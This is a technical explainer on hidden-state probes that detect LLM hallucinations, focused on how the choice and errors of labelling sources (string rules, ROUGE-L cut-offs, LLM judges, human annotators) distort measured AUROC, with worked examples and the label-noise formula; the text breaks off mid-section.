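# Hidden-state probes for detecting hallucinations: how the choice of labels shapes measured accuracy

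## How hidden-state probes work and where their labels come from

Large language models write fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call such output a hallucination, though they use the word loosely. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 31 different ways of framing it. A hidden-state probe is one tool for detecting hallucinations. It is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while it answers, and estimates how likely the answer is to be wrong. Probes take little compute to run, need no search engine or second model, and produce the estimate as soon as the answer is finished.

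A probe learns from examples that a person or an automated method has marked as hallucinated or correct. These marks are the labels, and whatever produces them is the label source. A probe's reported accuracy also depends on the labels, and studies produce them in very different ways.

### One question through the pipeline

Question-answering datasets such as TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, store each question with a short correct answer, called the reference answer. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, the question is "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and the reference answer is "Hartford". The language model sees only the question and writes something like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...".

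A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token answer therefore has 320 hidden states, and a simple probe takes only one of them as input.

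A probe's accuracy depends a good deal on which token's hidden state it reads. Many earlier studies used the last token of the question or of the answer. Orgad and colleagues tried every layer and found the signal strongest at what they call the exact answer tokens, which are those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" rather than "an iconic city". Middle to later layers usually worked best. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) still probes both the exact answer tokens and the final token.

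Next, a label source marks the answer as correct or hallucinated. Orgad and colleagues used a string rule for most of their ten datasets. Under this rule, an answer is correct if it contains the reference answer before any competing wrong answer. This answer contains "Hartford", so its label is *y* = 0, for correct. If the model had written "New Haven", the label would have been *y* = 1, for hallucinated.

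Once there are some thousands of hidden states with labels, the researchers fit a classifier to them. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a single number, and *p* is the estimated probability that the answer is hallucinated. The product *w · h* multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. If *w · h + b* comes to 1.4, then *p* is about 0.80. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* so that the following loss, added up over all the training answers, is as small as possible:

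−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

An answer with *p* = 0.80 adds 0.22 to the loss if its label is "hallucinated" and 1.61 if its label is "correct". A wrong label on a clear case therefore pushes the weights strongly in the wrong direction. The software that Orgad and colleagues used also adds a penalty for large weights. The language model stays frozen, and the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

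Finally, the researchers run the probe on answers they did not use for fitting and compare its scores with those answers' labels. Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 answers for training and another 10,000 for testing when a dataset was large enough.

The program also uses the reference answer to find the exact answer tokens. When the model's answer matches the reference, the program locates the tokens by searching for the match. When it does not, a separate language model extracts the short answer. Orgad and colleagues drop the questions on which this extraction fails, because a failure would reveal that the answer was wrong. Outside a benchmark there is no reference to match, but this looks like a practical problem rather than a fundamental one. In a trial on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, four models extracted their own short answers in 95% to 99% of cases.

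### Scoring a probe: AUROC

Studies of probes mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (some papers write AUC). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0.

| Answer | Probe score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney | 0.91 | hallucinated |
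| The capital of Canada is Ottawa | 0.74 | correct |
| The capital of Turkey is Istanbul | 0.66 | hallucinated |
| The capital of Connecticut is Hartford | 0.40 | correct |
| The capital of Brazil is Rio de Janeiro | 0.35 | hallucinated |
| The capital of Japan is Tokyo | 0.08 | correct |

Three hallucinated and three correct answers make nine pairs. Sydney outranks all three correct answers. Istanbul outranks Hartford and Tokyo but not Ottawa, and Rio de Janeiro outranks only Tokyo. Six of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.67.

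AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it. Researchers don't have to choose a cut-off to calculate it, but it can make a detector sound more useful than it would be as an alarm. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, measured an AUROC of 0.87 for a logistic-regression probe on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta. When the cut-off was set so that 10% of the genuine names, dates and citations raised a false alarm, the probe caught about 65% of the invented ones.

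A probe's AUROC also depends on which token's hidden state it uses. For Mistral-7b-Instruct on TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues got 0.71 from the last token of the answer and 0.85 from the exact answer tokens.

### The two places where labels enter

Suppose the label source makes one mistake in the table and marks the Ottawa answer as hallucinated. The four hallucinated answers and two correct ones now form eight pairs, seven of which are in the right order. The AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.88, although the probe has not changed. The definitions in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguish the AUROC researchers want, which is measured against the true labels, from the one they compute, which is measured against the output of a "correctness function", the paper's term for a label source.

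Labels are used both in the loss that sets *w* and *b* and in the final score. Usually the same source supplies the labels for both. Orgad and colleagues label training and test answers by the same rule. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) applied one labelling pipeline to 10,500 rows for training and development and to 5,000 separate test rows. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labelling adds noise to both the training and evaluation data.

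A probe can learn little from a label source's errors if they are random, but it can learn errors that follow a pattern. For example, if a source tends to mark long answers as hallucinated whether or not they are true, the probe can learn to do the same. This can raise its measured accuracy when the test labels contain the same pattern. Testing on held-out questions does not prevent this, because the same source labels the answers to those questions.

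### Label sources

The easiest way to get labels is to compare the words of the answer with those of the reference answer. A common measure is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the answer gives the precision *P*, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall *R*. The score is usually 2PR / (P + R). For "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" against "Hartford", the shared sequence is one word long, *P* is 1/6, *R* is 1, and the score is 0.29. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists published studies that use a cut-off of 0.3 and others that use 0.5. At either cut-off, this correct answer would count as hallucinated because the model replied in a full sentence.

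Searching for the reference anywhere in the answer avoids that problem but creates others. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) converts the reference and the response to lower case, searches the whole response, and labels it hallucinated if there is no match. This rule labels refusals such as "I don't know" as hallucinations, whereas Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals from their data. Short references can also match inside unrelated words, as "Iran" does inside "Tirana".

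A judge is a language model that is given an answer, usually with the question and the reference, and told to return a verdict. Unlike a string rule, it can recognise a paraphrase. Orgad and colleagues used a judge for the one dataset where a manual check showed that their string rule rejected correct answers. On TriviaQA, *NeuroActiSep* (2026) applies string matching first, then sends the answers that did not match to a judge, the open model GPT-OSS-20B. This can recover correct answers that the string rule missed, but false matches never reach the judge, so they stay in the data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *NeuroActiSep* sends every answer to the judge, since a truthful answer may share few words with the reference. The wording of the instruction also matters. Valjakka and colleagues point out that an influential 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues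 asked GPT-4 whether an answer meant the same as the expected answer, which is slightly different from asking whether it was true.

Human annotators can read an answer, look things up and weigh the wording, which a string rule cannot do. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, had three people check 245 statements by web search and took the majority verdict. The three agreed about 98% of the time, but all of them marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, which Azaria and Mitchell observe is true in winter. Labeling by hand is slow, so human-labeled sets tend to be small, and researchers often use them to check an automatic source instead of replacing it. Obeso and colleagues got their labels from a language model with web search and had a person relabel 50 items. The person and the model agreed on 84%.

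The creators of some benchmarks write both correct and incorrect answers in advance, so nobody has to assess them afterward. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" comes from a table and is labeled true. Replacing 1 with 34, the number from another row, produces a statement labeled false. These labels take little work to produce and are nearly free of error if the table is accurate. However, the language model only reads these texts, and its hidden states while reading someone else's error may not resemble those it has while making its own.

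### Factual correctness and faithfulness

A label source also needs a criterion for what counts as a hallucination, and two are common. Suppose a hotel guest gives an assistant the hotel's information sheet and asks when breakfast is. The sheet lists only the breakfast hours, 7 to 10, and leaves out that the pool opens at 8. The assistant replies, "From 7 to 10, and the pool opens at 8."

Under factual correctness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains something false, which this answer does not. Under faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains something that the given document or reference does not support, so this answer fails because the sheet doesn't mention the pool. Conversely, if the sheet were out of date and breakfast now started at 8, the reply "from 7 to 10" would be faithful but false.

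The right criterion depends on the task. For a summary of a document, it is usually faithfulness, and Valjakka and colleagues accept that. Their concern is with trivia questions, where there is no document and what matters is whether the answer is true. The labelling rule still has only a reference of a word or two to go by, and it treats that reference as the source document. The answer "Hartford, which lies on the Connecticut River" adds a true detail that the reference "Hartford" does not support. Valjakka and colleagues, who also define both criteria formally, argue that the common overlap rules, and asking GPT-4 whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing, in effect test faithfulness to the reference, even where a benchmark is meant to test factual correctness. Faithfulness is the stated aim of the main labels used by Salehmohamed and colleagues, which come from a judge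 that checks whether a supplied passage supports the answer.

### Detectors that sample several answers

The main alternative to a probe is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. If ten answers about the capital of Australia all name Canberra, the model is probably not guessing, but if four name Canberra, four Sydney and two Melbourne, it may well be guessing.

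Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this type, groups answers that mean the same, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. A wide spread signals a higher risk of hallucination. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales published in 2023, also relies on agreement among sampled responses, but it uses only their text. Sampling requires several generations where a probe needs one, and it cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time.

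Methods such as semantic entropy have no weights to fit, so they can produce a score without labels. Researchers need labels to measure how well the score separates hallucinated answers from correct ones and, in practice, to choose a cut-off for a yes-or-no alarm. Comparing a probe with semantic entropy on one benchmark gives the probe an advantage, because it has usually been trained on labels from the same source as the test labels.

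### Origins of the method

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a language model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They added an output to their models, P(IK), for the probability that "I know". The model computes it at the last token of the question, before writing an answer. To label each TriviaQA question, they had the model answer it 30 times and compared each answer with the reference as a string. A question with 20 correct answers and 10 wrong ones entered the training data as 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the labels reflected how often the model was right. Because string comparison is so literal, they put ten sample questions with answers before each question to keep the model's replies in the expected format.

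Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out TriviaQA questions. They counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct. P(IK) is a forerunner of the hidden-state probe but not quite an example of one, because they retrained the entire language model along with the new output.

Azaria and Mitchell left the language model frozen. Their detector, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), is a small neural network with three hidden layers, which makes it somewhat more flexible than logistic regression. They trained it on 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they built the statements from tables and made each false one by using a value from another row, as in the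 hydrogen example. For the scientific facts, ChatGPT supplied well-known facts and their opposites, two people checked them, and Azaria and Mitchell removed the 48 that either person doubted.

They trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning what true statements about one topic, such as cities, look like. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b, an earlier Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. They also tested it on the 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had generated and three people had checked. The labels for this test came from human judgement, while the training labels came from tables and ChatGPT. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, accuracy was 64% at best. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) also reports weak results for SAPLMA on statements that a language model generated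 from TriviaQA.

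## What wrong labels do to a measured AUROC

In the six-answer table of capital cities, one wrong label raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.88. On a benchmark with hundreds of answers, a single mistake barely changes the AUROC, but automatic label sources produce many. When these mistakes are unrelated to the detectors' scores, every detector looks worse than it is, but the better one still tends to get the higher AUROC. Mistakes that are related to the scores can make a useless detector look good. Santilli and colleagues analyse both cases in an appendix to their paper.

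### Errors that are independent of the score

Let *p* now stand for the share of "correct" labels that are right, and *q* for the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right. If a source labels 100 answers "correct" and 90 of them are, *p* is 0.9. Let *A* be the true AUROC.

The measured AUROC is the chance that a random answer with a "hallucinated" label gets a higher score than a random answer with a "correct" label. Either label may be wrong, so there are four kinds of pair:

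| "Hallucinated" label | "Correct" label | Share of pairs | Chance that the answer labelled hallucinated scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | pq | A |
| right | wrong | q(1 − p) | 0.5 |
| wrong | right | p(1 − q) | 0.5 |
| wrong | wrong | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1 − A |

If both labels are right, the detector orders the pair correctly with probability *A*, by definition. If only one is wrong, the answers are actually both hallucinated or both correct, so either is equally likely to score higher. If both are wrong, the labels are swapped, so a good detector's ordering usually counts as an error.

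The last column depends on the assumption that label errors are independent of the detector's score, given the truth. Among the truly correct answers, the ones that the source mislabels must have the same distribution of scores as the ones it labels correctly, and the same must hold among the hallucinated answers. Labels and scores can still be correlated overall, and they should be, because both are meant to follow the truth.

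Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up the rows gives

measured AUROC = pqA + 0.5q(1 − p) + 0.5p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − A)

*A* is multiplied by pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), which simplifies to p + q − 1. The terms without *A* add up to 1 − (p + q)/2. Rearranged, this is

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1)

Santilli and colleagues stop at the four-term version. They write TPR for *p* and TNR for *q*, which can mislead, because those abbreviations usually refer to the share of truly correct answers that get a "correct" label, and so on, rather than the other way round. The short version is older than the literature on hallucination. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved it for classifiers in general. They write α and β for the shares of wrong labels in the two groups, and their result is

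corrupted AUC = (1 − α − β) × clean AUC + (α + β)/2

which is the same formula, since α + β = 2 − p − q.

So independent errors pull every detector's measured AUROC towards 0.5. The factor p + q − 1 is the same for all detectors scored on the same labelled answers, so their ranking doesn't change as long as p + q is greater than 1. (Santilli and colleagues state the equivalent condition pq > (1 − p)(1 − q).) If p + q equals 1, the two labelled groups contain the same mixture of true and false answers, and every detector scores 0.5. Below 1, the ranking reverses, but a source that bad would do better with its labels swapped.

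A perfect detector, with *A* = 1, gets (p + q)/2. It reaches 1.0 only if all the labels are right.

The gaps between detectors also shrink. With a factor of 0.5, a true lead of 0.06 becomes a measured lead of 0.03, which is harder to distinguish from noise in a small test set. Independent errors don't change the ranking of detectors, but they do bias the measured AUROC toward 0.5. Santilli and colleagues describe this bias correctly in their appendix, although their main text calls the measured AUROC "noisy but *unbiased*" when errors are independent.

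### The formula with real error counts

Estimating this effect requires knowing how often a label source is wrong. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers and compared automatic labels with the human ones. Mistral-7B wrote 300 of the answers, of which people labeled 153 hallucinated and 147 correct. One of the automatic judges was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which assessed each answer twice, once with a faithfulness prompt and once with a factual-correctness prompt.

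With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini wrongly labeled 117 correct answers as hallucinated and missed 2 hallucinated ones. Of the 268 answers it labeled hallucinated, 151 were, so *q* is 151/268, or 0.56. Of the 32 it labeled correct, 30 were, so *p* is 30/32, or 0.94. The factor *p* + *q* − 1 is then 0.50, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.50, or about 0.68.

| Prompt | Wrongly marked hallucinated | Missed | p | q | True 0.85 becomes | Perfect detector gets |
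|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 117 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Factual correctness | 32 | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The AUROCs in the table are arithmetic from the error counts under the independence assumption. Nobody measured them.

The faithfulness prompt produces more than twice as many wrong labels, 119 against 56, yet the two scores for the same detector differ by only 0.04 because nearly all of the prompt's errors are in the group labelled hallucinated. The small group labelled correct contains very few. Errors in the opposite direction can lower the measured AUROC just as much. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, also judged these answers. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it wrongly marked only 2 correct answers as hallucinated but missed 117 hallucinated ones. Its factor is again 0.50, so 0.85 again becomes 0.68. A low AUROC therefore does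 not show whether the label source is too strict or too lenient.

The formula gives the average AUROC, but a single measurement can fall far from it when the labels put very few answers in one class. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, marked 144 of the 147 correct answers as hallucinated and missed none of the hallucinated ones. The formula also gives about 0.68 here, but only three answers are labeled "correct", so the measured AUROC depends on their scores and could take almost any value.

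Researchers often sample a judge's output with some randomness, which adds further noise because the same judge can label the same answer differently on different runs. In any single run, the resulting errors may happen to favor one detector over another, depending on which answers they affect. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that most earlier work ignores this randomness. They found that the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04 with one judge, and that averaging the AUROCs from four different judges roughly halved it.

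That average is steadier, but if each judge's labels shrink the AUROC toward 0.5, the average shrinks too. Taking a majority vote on each label before calculating the AUROC can remove random errors, but not an error that the judge makes every time. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that if a label is wrong at random less than half the time, its most frequent value over many draws is the true one.

### Why p and q change with the hallucination rate

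Santilli and colleagues' four quantities are constant across detectors tested on one set of labelled answers, which is all the ranking result requires. The paper describes them as constant properties of the label source, but they vary across datasets and language models even if the source behaves in exactly the same way.

Suppose a source marks 10% of correct answers as hallucinated and 10% of hallucinated answers as correct, at random. With 500 correct and 500 hallucinated answers, the group it labels hallucinated contains 450 hallucinated answers and 50 correct ones. With 900 correct and 100 hallucinated, that group contains 90 of each. *q* drops from 0.9 to 0.5, although the source's error rates have not changed.

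| Share of answers truly hallucinated | p | q | True 0.85 becomes | Perfect detector gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Menon and colleagues give the general relation. If π is the share of hallucinated answers, π′ the share of answers labelled hallucinated, ρ₋ the chance that the source flips a correct answer and ρ₊ the chance that it flips a hallucinated one, then

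1 − q = (1 − π)ρ₋ / π′ and 1 − p = πρ₊ / (1 − π′)

Ielanskyi and colleagues derive a simpler formula, A(1 − 2r) + r, for labels that flip at random with probability *r*. It assumes that hallucinated and correct answers are equally common. With *r* = 0.1, an AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78, which matches the first row of the table, but the formula would be quite inaccurate for the last row.

In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, people found hallucinations in 72.3% of answers to HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and in 30.3% of answers to TriviaQA. Because of this difference, a probe could be equally good on both datasets and still get different AUROCs, even if the same judge labels both.

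A label source that is accurate enough for a weak model may be too inaccurate for a stronger one that hallucinates less. GPT-5-mini with the factual-correctness prompt mislabeled about 22% of the correct Mistral-7B answers and 16% of the hallucinated ones. If it kept those rates on a model that hallucinated in only 10% of its answers, *q* would fall to 0.30 and a true AUROC of 0.85 would be measured as 0.60. This is only an illustration, since a better model writes different answers and the rates might well change.

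### Errors that go along with the score

A constructed example shows what can happen without independence. There are 100 answers, 25 in each combination of correct or wrong and short or long. Length is unrelated to correctness, so a detector that uses only length has a true AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the label source marks every long correct answer as hallucinated and labels the rest correctly.

The group labelled correct then consists of the 25 short correct answers, and the group labelled hallucinated has 75 answers, of which 50 are long. In a random pair with one answer from each group, the answer labelled hallucinated is long two times in three, and length ranks the pair as the labels do. Otherwise both answers are short, and the tie counts as half. The measured AUROC for length is therefore 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83.

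| Detector | Against the source's labels | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Perfect detector | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Probe that reproduces the labels | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Length, which is useless as a detector here, therefore ties with a perfect detector, and both score lower than a probe that has learned the label source's mistakes. The ranking is wrong even though only a quarter of the labels are wrong and *p* + *q* is well above 1 (*p* is 1.0 and *q* is 0.67). If the errors had been independent of length, length would have had an AUROC of 0.5.

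According to Santilli and colleagues, a detector's AUROC comes out too high if the detector tends to be confident about answers that the label source wrongly calls correct and doubtful about those it wrongly calls hallucinated. If the tendency is reversed, the AUROC comes out too low. Detectors differ in this tendency, so label errors can change their ranking. This can happen only if some feature of the question or answer both misleads the label source and affects the detector. Length is their main example. Rare words are another, because they can make a language model less certain and also reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

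Ielanskyi and colleagues have a formula for this situation too. In the notation used above, it splits the true AUROC into one value for the rightly labelled answers and another for the mislabelled ones, and replaces pqA and (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − A) accordingly. The two middle terms stay at 0.5, "by symmetry". But that symmetry is a form of independence, which the constructed example lacks. There, one third of the pairs consist of a long correct answer with a wrong label and a short correct answer with a right one. Length ranks the long answer higher in all of these pairs, rather than in half of them. Their formula therefore gives 0.67 for length, while direct counting gives 0.83. They checked the formula on synthetic random data and found practically no bias, but such data may not contain a feature like length that links the label errors to the scores. Their broader conclusion, that systematic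 label errors can affect detectors differently, doesn't depend on the formula.

No real label source marks every long correct answer as hallucinated, as the one in the example does, but overlap rules and faithfulness judges can come close because both penalise true additions to the reference. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by removing the elaborations from answers and having the faithfulness judge label the answers again. The share of correct answers that it marked as hallucinated fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A false alarm disappeared for 45 answers, and a new one appeared for 4. Because these errors depend on the content of the answer, they are unlikely to be independent of a detector that reads the same content.

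Detector rankings also provide evidence that label errors are not independent. If they were, changing the label source would not change the order of the detectors, apart from sampling noise. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the label source that made each detector look best. With labels averaged over several language models, answer length was among the three best scores in 31% of their comparisons. With the label source most favourable to it, answer length was among the three best in 56%.

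Label errors are most plausibly independent of a detector's scores when they are unrelated to how the answer is written, such as a typing error in the dataset or a judge's random choice of words. Faulty reference answers are a borderline case. When Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, they found mostly obvious labelling problems, with conflicting names listed as acceptable answers. These problems come from the question rather than the model's answer, but ambiguous questions may also make a language model more uncertain, and the scores of a detector that measures uncertainty would then correlate with the label errors.

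If one language model both supplies the labels and forms part of the detector, the two are connected more directly, because the model's misconceptions affect both. Santilli and colleagues warn that this could inflate the detector's AUROC, though they think the relatively low error rate of judges limits the effect.

### Training and testing on one label source

A probe also learns from labels, so errors can affect it before anyone measures its AUROC. Random errors do surprisingly little harm at this stage. If the source flips labels with fixed chances ρ₋ and ρ₊, the probability that an answer gets a "hallucinated" label is

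ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₋ − ρ₊) × (probability that it is hallucinated)

With ρ₋ = 0.2 and ρ₊ = 0.1, the probability that an answer is labelled hallucinated runs from 0.2 for an answer that is certainly correct to 0.9 for one that is certainly hallucinated. This range is narrower than 0 to 1, but the answers stay in the same order, and AUROC depends only on the order. A classifier that predicts the noisy labels as well as possible therefore ranks the answers as well as possible. Menon and colleagues prove a version of this, with a bound on how far the classifier's AUROC can fall below the best possible. The bound grows in proportion to 1/(p + q − 1), so noisier labels require more training data.

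In one experiment, researchers randomly flipped training labels in standard datasets, 100 times for each noise level, and tested the classifiers on clean labels. On Spambase, a collection of emails marked as spam or not, the AUROC fell from 0.975 without noise to 0.951 with 20% of positive and 40% of negative training labels flipped. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 0.991 to 0.988. Flipping the test labels at the same rates would have lowered the measured AUROC far more. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.951 would have scored about 0.69, assuming equally large classes.

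The theorem requires a model flexible enough to fit the noisy probabilities, and Menon and colleagues used a small neural network. Hidden-state probes usually use logistic regression, whose probabilities always run from 0 to 1 and can't level off at 0.2 and 0.9. So the theorem gives a reason to expect probes to cope with random noise, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Systematic errors differ because the probe learns them along with the truth. In the constructed example, the label source in effect marks an answer as hallucinated if it is wrong or long. Logistic regression can represent that rule if the hidden state encodes both correctness and length. A probe that exactly reproduces the labels has an AUROC of 1.0 against them and 0.75 against the truth. A probe that adds the two signals, and so gives its highest scores to answers that are both wrong and long, also gets 1.0 against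 the labels but 0.88 against the truth.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that noise that varies between examples preserves the order of the probabilities under additional conditions. One condition is that, for every example, the chance of a flip if it is truly positive and the chance if it is truly negative add up to less than 1. The constructed source breaks this condition because it gives a long answer the same label whether the answer is true or false, so those labels contain no information about truth.

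When the training and test labels come from the same source, more training data can make the problem worse, because the probe gets better at predicting that source's labels.

Sampling-based detectors such as semantic entropy have no weights to fit, so wrong labels affect the detector itself only if researchers use them to choose its settings. Wrong labels still affect the test results. Many of these detectors' scores involve the probability of a whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, each below 1, and so tends to fall as answers get longer. The scores can therefore correlate with length without any training.

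In the constructed example, a sampling-based detector that separated true from false perfectly would score 0.83, and the label-copying probe would score 1.0. The probe would score higher only because it makes the same errors as the label source. A second label source that makes different errors can reveal this. Santilli and colleagues made that possible by training separate probes on labels from a judge and from ROUGE-L.

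### Whether a measured AUROC can be corrected

If the errors are independent and *p* and *q* are known, the formula works in reverse:

A = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (p + q − 1)

A sample of answers labelled by people can be used to estimate *p* and *q*. Menon and colleagues also show how to estimate the error rates from the noisy labels alone. If some answers in the dataset are unmistakably hallucinated, and the source labels only 90% of such answers as hallucinated, it must be mislabelling the other 10%. This again requires a flexible model. They warn that plain logistic regression can predict probabilities close to 1 whatever the noise, so the usual probe would not work for this.

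When errors are dependent, the correction can move the AUROC further from its true value. In the constructed example, p + q − 1 is 0.67 and length has a measured AUROC of 0.83. The correction raises this to 1.0, which would make a useless detector look perfect. There is also no general remedy. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) uses imperfect labels to estimate the best AUC that any classifier could reach, but it excludes errors that vary arbitrarily from one example to the next, because recovering the truth from them would require further assumptions.

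The formula offers one check on independence, because under independence a detector can exceed the ceiling of (p + q)/2 only by sampling luck. The correction gives the label-copying probe an AUROC of 1.25, which is impossible, so independence must fail there. Similarly, the ceiling for GPT-5-mini's faithfulness labels on the Mistral-7B answers is 0.75, so a probe that scored 0.85 against them would almost certainly share some of the judge's errors. A score at or below the ceiling does not establish independence, since length scores exactly at the ceiling in the constructed example.

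## How far automatic labels agree with human annotators

The error counts used in the previous section's arithmetic come from the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, who compared the human labels for their 900 answers with labels from word-overlap scores, an entailment model and seven judges. Some automatic sources agreed with the human labels nearly as well as two people agreed with each other, while others did hardly better than chance. How well a source agreed depended at least as much on the criterion it applied as on how capable it was.

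Valjakka and colleagues cite earlier research on automatic summaries, which found that overlap scores such as ROUGE-L poorly predicted what human annotators considered factual or faithful. Maynez, Pagnoni, Honovich and their colleagues published this work between 2020 and 2022.

### The rules in published papers

Valjakka and colleagues checked how five 2024 papers on hallucination detectors labelled short answers. Two of the detectors, from Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues, use a model's internal states. The other three, from Duan and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues, and Qiu and Miikkulainen, use sampled answers.

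| Paper | Rule for counting an answer as correct |
|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5, or sentence similarity above 0.5 |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L above 0.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5 and, as a separate measure, cosine similarity above 0.9 |
| Yin and colleagues | ROUGE-L of at least 0.5, with a cut-off of 0.3 and an entailment model as extra checks |
| Farquhar and colleagues | GPT-4 decides whether the answer means the same as the expected answer |

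Sentence similarity and cosine similarity both compare vectors that a language model computes from the two texts. A cosine similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

When the reference is short, a ROUGE-L cut-off effectively limits how long an answer can be. If the reference is a single word and an answer of *n* words contains it, precision is 1/*n*, recall is 1, and the score is 2/(*n* + 1). A correct answer therefore reaches a cut-off of 0.3 only if it has at most five words, and a cut-off of 0.5 only if it has at most three.

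### The two criteria in symbols

Valjakka and colleagues treat an answer *a* as a set of claims and write *R* for the reference answers. R ⊨ c means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim *c*, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts *c*. A label of 1 means hallucinated:

y_faith = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊭ c

y_fact = 1 if some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is verifiable and not true

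A verifiable claim is a specific one, such as a date, a name or a number. The formulas differ because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. For the question "What is the capital of France?" and the reference "Paris", they give these labels:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0 | 0 |
| Lyon | 1 | 1 |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | 1 | 1 |
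| Paris, which lies on the Seine | 1 | 0 |

The paper focuses on the last case, a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. The formulas also classify vague remarks differently. For example, "Paris, a city with a special atmosphere" counts as hallucinated only under faithfulness, because the reference does not support the claim but nobody could check whether it is true.

The factual-correctness label still depends partly on the reference answer. An answer that contradicts the reference gets a 1 even if the answer is true. TriviaQA has some faulty references, so these labels don't always reflect whether an answer is true.

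### 900 answers and two annotators

Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered the same 300 questions, about 100 each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. An annotator compared each answer with the reference and checked any claim this did not settle on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web. Refusals and vague answers counted as not hallucinated unless they contained a specific error or contradicted the reference.

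One person labelled all 900 answers, and the study uses these labels as the ground truth. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, or 90%.

Raw agreement can mislead when a source gives nearly every answer the same label. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked 297 of the 300 Mistral-7B answers as hallucinated. It agreed with the annotator on 156 of them, or 52%, but only because about half of the answers really were hallucinated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

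κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

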